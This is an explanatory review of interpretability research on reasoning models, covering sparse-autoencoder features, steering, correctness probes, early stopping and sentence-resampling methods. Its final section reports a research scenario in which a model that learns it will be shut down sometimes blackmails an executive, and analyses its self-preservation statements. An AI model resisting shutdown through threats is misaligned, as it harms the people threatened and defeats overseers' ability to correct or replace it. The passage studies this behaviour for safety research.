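Suppose the list contains only "wait" and "maybe", which are equally common. Feature A has a share of 0.20 near the words and 0.05 elsewhere, and is equally active around both words, so it scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Feature B has the same shares, but 90% of its activity near the words is around "wait". Its evenness of 0.47 becomes 0.59 when raised to the power 0.7, so it scores 0.20 × 0.59 − 0.05 = 0.07. The score therefore favours features that respond to all the hesitation words on the list, and a feature that detected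 only hesitant wording would score very high.

The team read the passages that activated the 200 top-scoring features and judged that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The team ran further tests on the nine best and on feature 3942, which shortened the reasoning. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers for some of these features, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets.

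| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16441 | 60.0% (14,000) | 95.0% (4,100) | 54.0% (8,300) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

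The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points together with reasoning that is 20.5% longer, but those figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the gain on MATH-500, while feature 16778 produced the extra length and gained only 0.8 points. Feature 61104 produced the largest improvement on AIME and made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests.

The gains are also uncertain. The rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME is four problems out of 30, and is the best result from ten features. On MATH-500, the team had chosen nine of the ten features because they raised accuracy on that same test, so some of the improvement is probably luck. The main results compare steering with no steering, but a comparison with randomly chosen features would better test whether the features selected with ReasonScore are special.

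Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it on the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
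|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

They conclude that these features emerge through reasoning training. That seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues, who found a usable backtracking direction in the same base model. Both could be right, because a model can have a direction that its SAE doesn't learn as a separate feature. The matching is also unreliable, since it missed at least 40% of the features even in the model they came from. Training one SAE on several checkpoints together avoids matching features between dictionaries.

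### Sentence-level features without a word list

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the word list. Their method, RISE, splits a chain of thought into steps at line breaks and represents each step by the model's activation at the break. They trained an SAE with only 2,048 features, without labels, on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers to 500 mathematics problems.

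After training the dictionary, the researchers used GPT-5 to sort the steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else, then looked up which features each group activated most. The features for reflection and backtracking formed two overlapping clusters. Although the dictionary is unsupervised, the researchers still needed to know what reflection was before they could find its features.

To steer the model, the team averaged the reflection-specific features into one vector and scaled the activation's component along it at the end of each step. Without steering, the model wrote an average of 90.5 reflective steps on AIME 2025 problems. Removing the component lowered this to 73.6, and doubling it raised the count to 131.0. The vector also worked outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, strengthening the component raised the number of reflective steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and weakening it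 lowered the number to 45.4.

The researchers made these changes after the last layer, where the model only converts the altered activation into probabilities for the next token. The intervention can therefore only change which word is likely to open the next step, and everything after that follows from the word the model has written. The experiment shows that the first word of a step strongly influences whether the model reflects, but it can't show that an internal state of reflection was driving the choice.

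Zhang and colleagues also used RISE to look for a behaviour that is hard to define by its wording. They searched for features that made the model's next-token predictions less spread out, and called the result a confidence vector. Steering with it on AIME 2025 cut reflective steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Steps now tended to start with numbers and less often with "Wait" or "Alternatively". This agrees with the earlier finding that confidence suppresses backtracking, but the team again worked at the last layer, so the vector may simply make predictable opening words more likely.

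### Thinking compared with direct answering

Researchers can make a distilled R1 model skip its chain of thought by leaving the space between the thinking markers empty. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. They trained one SAE on the model's normal reasoning and another on its direct answers, both at layer 13, and compared the 20 most active features from each on three levels of mathematics problems.

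When the model was thinking, a single feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on the hardest. When it answered directly, the leading feature accounted for 37 on easy problems and all 100 on the hardest. The researchers infer that the model relies on the same few features at every difficulty when thinking, but uses different features depending on the problem when answering directly.

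This contrast is hard to judge because the two SAEs were trained separately, one on 108 million tokens and the other on 65 million, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the SAEs themselves. The text was also different. The leading thinking feature responded to phrases such as "Let's see" and "isn't working", while the leading feature in direct answers responded mostly to LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas.

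The team then suppressed each of the three most active thinking features while the model wrote its chain of thought.

| Suppressed feature | Change in phrases such as "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | Change in output length | Final answers still in the required box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | +107% | 0% |

Cheng, Lu and colleagues describe the longer output as compensation for lost reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the model broke down and started to loop. Its vocabulary became 37% to 63% less varied, and it almost never produced a properly formatted answer. Since these were the most active features in the layer, removing them would probably do serious damage whatever they represented. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent link to reasoning would show how much of the effect is specific to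 the reasoning features.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

All these methods could be finding features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Galichin's SAE. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text.

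They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried putting three at the front, scattering them, replacing existing words, adding short phrases, and including the words that usually came before. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, although a few stray words should barely affect a feature that tracks reasoning.

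In Galichin's SAE, the figure was 77% for features chosen with mathematical reasoning and 59% for features chosen with general questions. These totals include small effects and use, for each feature, the kind of insertion that affected it most. Large effects alone account for 46% and 25%, respectively.

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on 248 features that insertion had not ruled out. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, examined what activated each feature, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds per feature. None of the features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

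They also explain why an SAE might capture cue words rather than the rest of the reasoning. In a simplified example, every reasoning passage contains a cue with strength 3 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but varies with the problem, so it spreads over 100 directions at 0.3 each. A common method for keeping SAEs sparse subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.5, from every value and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. The cue is reduced to 2.5, and the other hundred values become zero. Real training is more complicated, but Galichin's SAE used a penalty of this kind, and Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for the top-k method that Cheng, Lu and colleagues used.

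This is strong evidence against taking a feature's label at face value. But as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, SAEs could still contain information about reasoning that is spread over many features. Their standard is also strict, because a feature that usually tracked backtracking would fail if a determined search found a few exceptions. They chose features by how well those features separated two kinds of text, so the result doesn't directly cover the 46 that Galichin's team selected. But ReasonScore selects features for their activity around particular words, which should make it at least as vulnerable to the same problem.

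Cue words do play some role in reasoning. A feature for "wait" would therefore be related to reasoning, but it would not distinguish the two uses of the word that Hwang and colleagues identified.

The problem may lie partly in analysing one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They argue that a good backtracking feature should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" but not to "Please wait by the entrance". When they removed the cue words from examples of backtracking, their SAE still detected 66% of the examples, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is not a reasoning model, so the experiment shows how well an SAE can recognise backtracking in text, but not how a model decides to backtrack.

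### Task format and probes

Probes can pick up surface patterns in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode turned off. The questions were deductive, inductive or abductive (asking for the best explanation of some observations), and each type came from its own benchmark. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

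The probe could have done so just by recognising the benchmark. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format.

Each benchmark in Sahoo and colleagues' study supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing all information about the benchmark also removed all information about the type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly well, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their correction may have removed genuine signal. A study designed this way can't separate reasoning from format. Researchers would need questions that require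 different types of reasoning but share the same format and similar wording.

The team's steering test is also inconclusive. Steering from one type of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tried it on, compared with 31.7% for steering in random directions. With at most 15 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing thinking with direct answering has the same weakness, because the style of the text changes with the mode. One remedy is to choose features by their effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature's activity varies across ordinary text does not, in general, determine the effect of changing that feature. They asked Gemma-2-9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked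 first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo, Li and Chen used the model's gradients to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. These predictions were right 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from activations alone. They tested no reasoning models and measured the effect on a single answer, not a long chain of thought. Still, the result may help explain why only nine of Galichin's 46 features clearly improved accuracy, since ReasonScore measures where a feature is active, which does not reliably predict the effect of steering it.

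## Probes and circuits for self-verification

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer that is already right. They may have no internal signal that the answer is right, or they may have one and keep writing anyway. To look for such a signal, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025).

### Probing intermediate answers

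A chain of thought usually states several candidate answers before the final one. The team split each chain into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer in each chunk and compared it with the known solution. The team merged chunks without an answer into a neighbour that had one. The probe received the last layer's activation at the chunk's final token and learned to predict whether the answer was right. The team allowed the probe to be a small neural network, but ended up with a linear one in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

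The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes reached 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.82 on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and 0.67 on KnowLogic (logic puzzles).

Plain accuracy is less informative because most of the answers were correct. About 77% of this model's answers to the MATH training problems were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have scored close to the trained probe's 80%. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was 83% accurate but identified very few of the wrong answers.

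Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. If a probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.8 and 75 of them are right, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.05. The calibration error averages such gaps over the range of scores. It was below 0.1 for 21 of the 24 combinations and 0.13 or 0.14 for the other three, though the paper describes the errors as below 0.1.

The next table shows how well the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred to other datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

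| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes generally transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but this varied by model. In QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. On AIME, the probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their scores no longer matched the share of correct answers, so a stopping rule tuned on easier problems could fail there.

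A probe can predict correctness by detecting something that correlates with it, as Sahoo and colleagues showed for task format. It might also detect difficulty, since models answer most easy problems correctly. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that the MATH problems were public before these models were trained, so a probe might partly detect memorised answers.

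Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. *HSRM* (2026) reports such a comparison for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, using a verifier that reads the model's activations. The verifier's AUROC was 0.884 when it read only activations from the text after the chain of thought, and 0.672 when it also read those from the chain. The activations therefore carry some information about whether a particular attempt is correct, at least once the chain of thought is finished.

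Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got a less encouraging result. Their probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.852 across problems, but it didn't give wrong attempts significantly higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem. They had only 14 problems with both right and wrong attempts, too few to rule out a real difference.

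### Stopping when the probe is confident

If a probe can detect that an intermediate answer is right, the model could stop there. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accepting the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens, while 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

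The researchers conclude that the model encodes correctness but fails to use it efficiently. The savings show that much of the later text was unnecessary, but not that the model doesn't use the signal, because DeepSeek's reward for correct answers did little to train R1 to stop early, and the distilled models learned from R1's text. The test also covered only one model on one dataset, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. When Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its chains exceeded that limit, so the savings on hard problems could be quite different.

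Later studies extended early stopping to larger models, using probes that predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, perhaps because few tokens in a long chain encode the answer. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, worked much better.

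On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The probe results also gave some support to the link between doubt and backtracking. On MMLU-Redux, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses.

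Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, trained attention probes to detect when a model's answer has settled. On MATH-500, stopping at that point saved a median of 48% of the chain of thought in Qwen3-14B and 35% in gpt-oss-20b. The probes fired too early in 2% and 6% of chains, respectively. The researchers excluded problems that the models could solve without a chain of thought, so the savings don't come from the easiest cases.

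A simpler method interrupts the model at intervals, asks for an answer and stops once the answer stays the same. This can stop the model on a wrong answer. In one case from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a model answered 0 in 27 consecutive trials, over nearly half of its reasoning chain, before it worked out the correct answer of −24/25. Probes don't need these trial answers, but they do need training for each model. *TERMINATOR* (2026), another early-stopping method, uses a separate probe for every model, and according to the paper, a probe is unlikely to transfer between model families without further training.

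### Readable information and used information

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the later layers use only the first to compute the next word. If the second entry is 1 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one, a probe can read correctness from it perfectly, but changing that entry won't change the text.

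Yuan and colleagues tried changing the signal in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Removing the direction their probe had learned for errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and how strongly they removed it. Replacing activations from a wrong attempt with those from a right one cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, though the replacement may have lowered accuracy simply by disrupting the rest of the computation.

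They also used the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts, which requires no change to the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.95 across different problems, so it seems to have been much better at identifying problems the model would get wrong than at identifying which attempts at a given problem were wrong.

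To rule out memorised answers, Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters from scratch. It solved arithmetic puzzles by search, with an explicit marker for each return to an earlier state. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering the model along directions found by three methods didn't consistently improve accuracy. Even vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely, at best, corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 others wrong.

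These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model might use a correctness signal only to decide whether to stop or try again. In that case, pushing the signal towards "right" would make the model accept its current answer without improving it. A better test than accuracy would then be whether the model's verdict on its own answer changes.

### The countdown circuit

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies self-verification in a model whose verdicts are easy to locate. The researchers used a version of the R1-Zero recipe to train Qwen2.5-3B on the countdown task, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 ÷ 20. The model's chains of thought became so uniform that it followed every attempt with either "(this works)" or a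 note such as "(not 28)", so the researchers could examine its activations just before each verdict.

Linear probes at this point predicted the verdict with over 90% accuracy at most layers. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could also reverse the verdict. In one example with a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and accepted it, writing "Yes, we got it!" The team gives only a few such examples.

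The team then looked for the parts of the model that produce the signal. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in the model's weights. At every layer, the team took the 50 vectors closest to the probe's success direction and the 50 closest to its failure direction. Under the logit lens, many of the success vectors corresponded to words such as "success" and "correctly", and many of the failure vectors to words for "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese.

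To check an attempt, the model also needs the target, which appears only in the prompt. The team found that 33 of the 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had reached it. They ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors, then switched them off one by one. The model stopped confirming its answers once three heads, all in layer 17, were off.

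The main tests used 300 problems that the model normally solved and confirmed:

| Parts switched off | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Success vectors | The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.54, but it remained the most likely word |
| Success and failure vectors | The model failed to confirm its answer more often than with the success vectors off |
| All 33 heads | The model almost always failed to confirm its answer |
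| The 3 heads in layer 17 | The model almost always failed to confirm its answer |

Switching off the failure vectors makes the model less likely to accept a right answer because its feed-forward blocks give inactive vectors small negative weights. A failure vector with a negative weight points towards success, so these vectors had been helping the model confirm the answer.

Turning off the three heads deactivated most of the success vectors. The model then labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept searching, even though its own text contained the right number. This gives the causal account that the probing studies lacked, in which the heads bring in information about the target, the success vectors respond to it, and the model's verdict depends on it.

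The experiment doesn't show where the model compares its result with the target. Any method of checking would fail without access to the target, and these heads may only supply it. The three heads also aren't unique, since other ways of ranking heads produced sets of up to 17 that also disabled verification. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found only necessary parts of a circuit.

The study's biggest limitation is its task, Countdown, which states the number that the answer must equal. Most mathematics problems offer nothing so direct to check an answer against. The study also can't show how a model checks a proof or a fact, which requires knowledge stored in the model's weights, and it examined only one small model in detail.

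The team looked for similar parts in two other models, giving each five worked examples so it would write in the same format. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, switching off the 33 heads still disrupted verification, but switching off only the three heads had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore have concentrated a mechanism that was already there.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the team had to switch off 351 of the 1,920 heads (18%). Even then, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then corrected itself with a sentence beginning "Wait". Removing that many heads is a blunt intervention. The recovery suggests that the larger model has other ways to check its solutions.

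### Steering verdicts in Qwen3

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found a direction that changes verdicts on more varied problems. They asked Qwen3-8B to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions written by other models. For some flawed solutions, the model caught the mistake in certain runs and missed it in others. To get the direction, the team averaged the activations just before the paragraph that judged the faulty step, and subtracted the average for misses from the average for catches. Because both groups came from the same solutions, the difficulty of the problem can't explain the difference between them.

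With the model's thinking mode off, adding this vector reduced missed errors by up to 33.3% on a set of competition problems. A second vector, built to make the model more lenient, reduced false rejections of correct solutions by up to 56.5%. The effects were strongest around layer 22 of 36. But the first vector also increased false rejections, and the second increased missed errors, so the vectors seem to control how readily the model rejects a step more than how well it distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones.

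The team reduced this trade-off by using a probe to choose the steering direction for each solution. In thinking mode, on solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, Qwen3-8B then found the first error in 21.5% of flawed solutions, up from 18.0%, but accepted 76.2% of correct ones, down from 78.6%. In this setup, a correctness signal improves the verdicts slightly, but only because an external program reads it and acts on it.

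No one has run a comparable test on the verdicts of QwQ-32B or the full R1. Yan and colleagues did test whether their reflection direction could predict if QwQ's answer was correct, but the AUROC was 0.564, barely above chance. The last layer's activation did no better in their setup, at 0.555, although Zhang's probes had worked well on the same model's answers to MATH problems. Steering QwQ to reflect less therefore changes how often it checks its work, but there is little evidence that the steering acts on a signal of correctness.

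## Resampling experiments on the influence of single reasoning steps

Resampling replaces a sentence in a model's written reasoning and lets the model continue, whereas steering and probing work on its activations. Researchers learn little from a single continuation, because the model picks each token partly at random and could write many different chains of thought for the same problem. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model continue 100 times from every sentence and compared the resulting answers.

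They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. After running it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems, they chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, since no single sentence can matter much on a problem the model always gets right. For each problem they kept one chain that ended correctly and one that didn't. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, which the paper illustrates with a problem about the area of a circle:

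| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | The task is to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm |
| Plan generation | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." |
| Fact retrieval | The area of a circle is πr² |
| Active computation | With r = 5, the area is 25π |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." |
| Result consolidation | So the area is 25π square cm |
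| Self-checking | "Let me verify" |
| Final answer | "Therefore, the answer is..." |

Calculation accounted for about a third of the sentences and fact retrieval for a fifth. Planning and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, made up about 15% each.

### Two measures of importance

The simpler measure is forced-answer importance. The team interrupted the model after each sentence and added "Therefore, the final answer is" to make it answer immediately. They did this 100 times per sentence and measured how much the mix of answers changed from before the sentence to after it.

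Calculations scored highest under forced answering, but a calculation may follow almost automatically from a plan the model chose 20 sentences earlier. Forced answering does not measure that plan's influence, because the model can't yet answer correctly when it has only made the plan.

Counterfactual importance avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, the team generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. They then dropped the cases in which T meant much the same as S, using a second model that turns sentences into vectors. Two sentences counted as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median in the dataset. The importance of S is:

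importance(S) = D[answers when T replaces S and differs in meaning ‖ answers when S stays]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. To calculate it, multiply each answer's probability in the first set by the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, then add up the results. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical.

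In an example with invented numbers, a model answers a problem with either 12 or 15, and 12 is correct. The researcher tests the sentence "Let me count the cases that fail instead." When the researcher keeps it, 70 of 100 continuations end in 12. When the researcher removes it, the model writes nearly the same sentence again in 40 of 100 continuations, and 28 of those end in 12. In the other 60 it writes something different, and only 18 of those end in 12.

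| Continuations (invented numbers) | Answer 12 | Answer 15 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 70% | 30% | – |
| Sentence removed, all 100 | 46% | 54% | 0.12 |
| Sentence removed, only the 60 with a different meaning | 30% | 70% | **0.34** |

The last figure is the counterfactual importance: 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = −0.25 + 0.59 = 0.34. Without the filter, the 40 near-copies would have made the effect look much smaller. The score measures only the size of the shift, so a sentence that made the answer wrong could score just as high.

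### Planning and doubt outrank calculation

By this measure, planning and uncertainty management scored higher than fact retrieval and calculation. The team left out the end of each chain, where over 98% of continuations already gave the same answer.

One of their chains shows why the two measures disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The model counts five digits, multiplies by four and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three bits. The share of continuations that end correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Then, in sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. No sentence in the chain has a higher counterfactual importance. Forced answering doesn't detect this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet when it has to answer.

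A sentence can score high only if the model could easily have written something different in its place. The text before sentence 13 is the same in all the continuations, so only chance decides whether the model proposes the conversion. Calculations vary less, because the model more often writes the same one again. This also makes their scores less reliable, since Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. The ranking therefore shows where chains of thought branch, but arithmetic may still matter, because a wrong sum could ruin the answer even if the model rarely writes one.

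The team repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems and got the same ranking, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. But both models learned to reason by imitating the same examples from DeepSeek, so they may share R1's way of organising a solution. In this repeat, the team also didn't test other kinds of problem or models that had reinforcement learning of their own.

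### Evidence from attention

Resampling needs no access to a model's internals, but the team also examined attention heads. They averaged each head's attention over pairs of sentences at least four apart and calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others, which the team called receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. The team identified receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

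The same heads tended to score highly across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. The 16 highest-scoring heads also tended to attend to the same sentences (a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads). They attended most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and little to calculation.

Self-checking is the exception, with fairly low counterfactual importance. Later sentences may refer back to a check even if it did not change the course of the reasoning. A sentence's position also affects its score, because sentences late in a chain share attention with more earlier sentences. The team found no sign that this explained their results, but did not fully correct for it.

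*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same kind of score to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and uses Gemini 3 to label the top-scoring sentences. Many of them again involve planning or self-reflection. This extends the attention result to another model size, but not to another source of training text.

Whether reasoning training produces receiver heads is unclear. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through the top heads as in its base model on the same text. The Llama model showed no such difference from its base model.

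The team also tested whether the receiver heads matter by switching them off on 32 MATH problems. The intact model scored 64.1%. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads the team chose. Removing 512 receiver heads cut accuracy to 27.7%, while removing the same number of other heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3%. The gap is statistically significant, but it appears only when the model has lost over a quarter of its heads and already performs badly.

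A third method tests how one sentence affects another. The team kept the text fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This isolates direct effects, whereas resampling also counts effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the 66666 example, this method linked the model's early doubt about 20 bits to the later result of 19 bits and to the sentence explaining the discrepancy.

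The effects measured by masking correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Receiver-head scores correlated with resampling at a similar level, 0.22. Because these correlations are so weak, the methods must often give different results for individual sentences, even where they give high scores to the same categories. Masking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the measured effect may come from that disruption.

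### Hand-edited text and ideas that return

In many earlier experiments, researchers edited chains of thought by hand. They would insert a sentence such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?" and, if the output did not change, conclude that the text had little influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that such edits can mislead because the model would probably not have written that sentence at that point, and may ignore it or quickly correct course.

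They tested this with a scenario in which the model runs a company's email. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to expose him. They tried to discourage the threats by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different chains of thought, produced by the same model or by other models. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

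The sentences from elsewhere barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. The team also checked the text just after each insertion and repeated this check on mathematics problems, where the pattern was different:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
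|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | **32.3%** | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences least often. In mathematics, it ignored them most often and handwritten ones least often, although resampled sentences still had a slightly larger effect on average. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Their case against hand editing is therefore weaker for mathematics than for decisions, and most tests for useless reasoning steps edit mathematics.

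Resampling can make an idea look unimportant even when the answer depends on it. After the researcher removes the idea, the model may produce it again a few sentences later and reach the same answer.

The team's solution is to remove the idea each time it returns. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that sentence. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

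In the invented example, suppose the idea of counting failures returns later in 20 of the 60 continuations that began differently, and 14 of these 20 end in the correct answer, 12. Only 4 of the other 40 do. Using only the 40 continuations where the idea never returns lowers the share of correct answers from 30% to 10% and raises the importance from 0.34 to 0.79. But these 40 may differ from the others in more than the missing idea. If the model rushed to an answer in many of them, for instance, the score would include the effect of rushing.

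The correction substantially changed the blackmail results. The team studied four open models, including an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 20 chains per model and 100 continuations per sentence. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally influential. Under the stricter measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect (about 0.001 to 0.003). These statements also disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind. They don't seem to lead to the blackmail, though the researchers acknowledge that the model could still have some internal drive to preserve itself.

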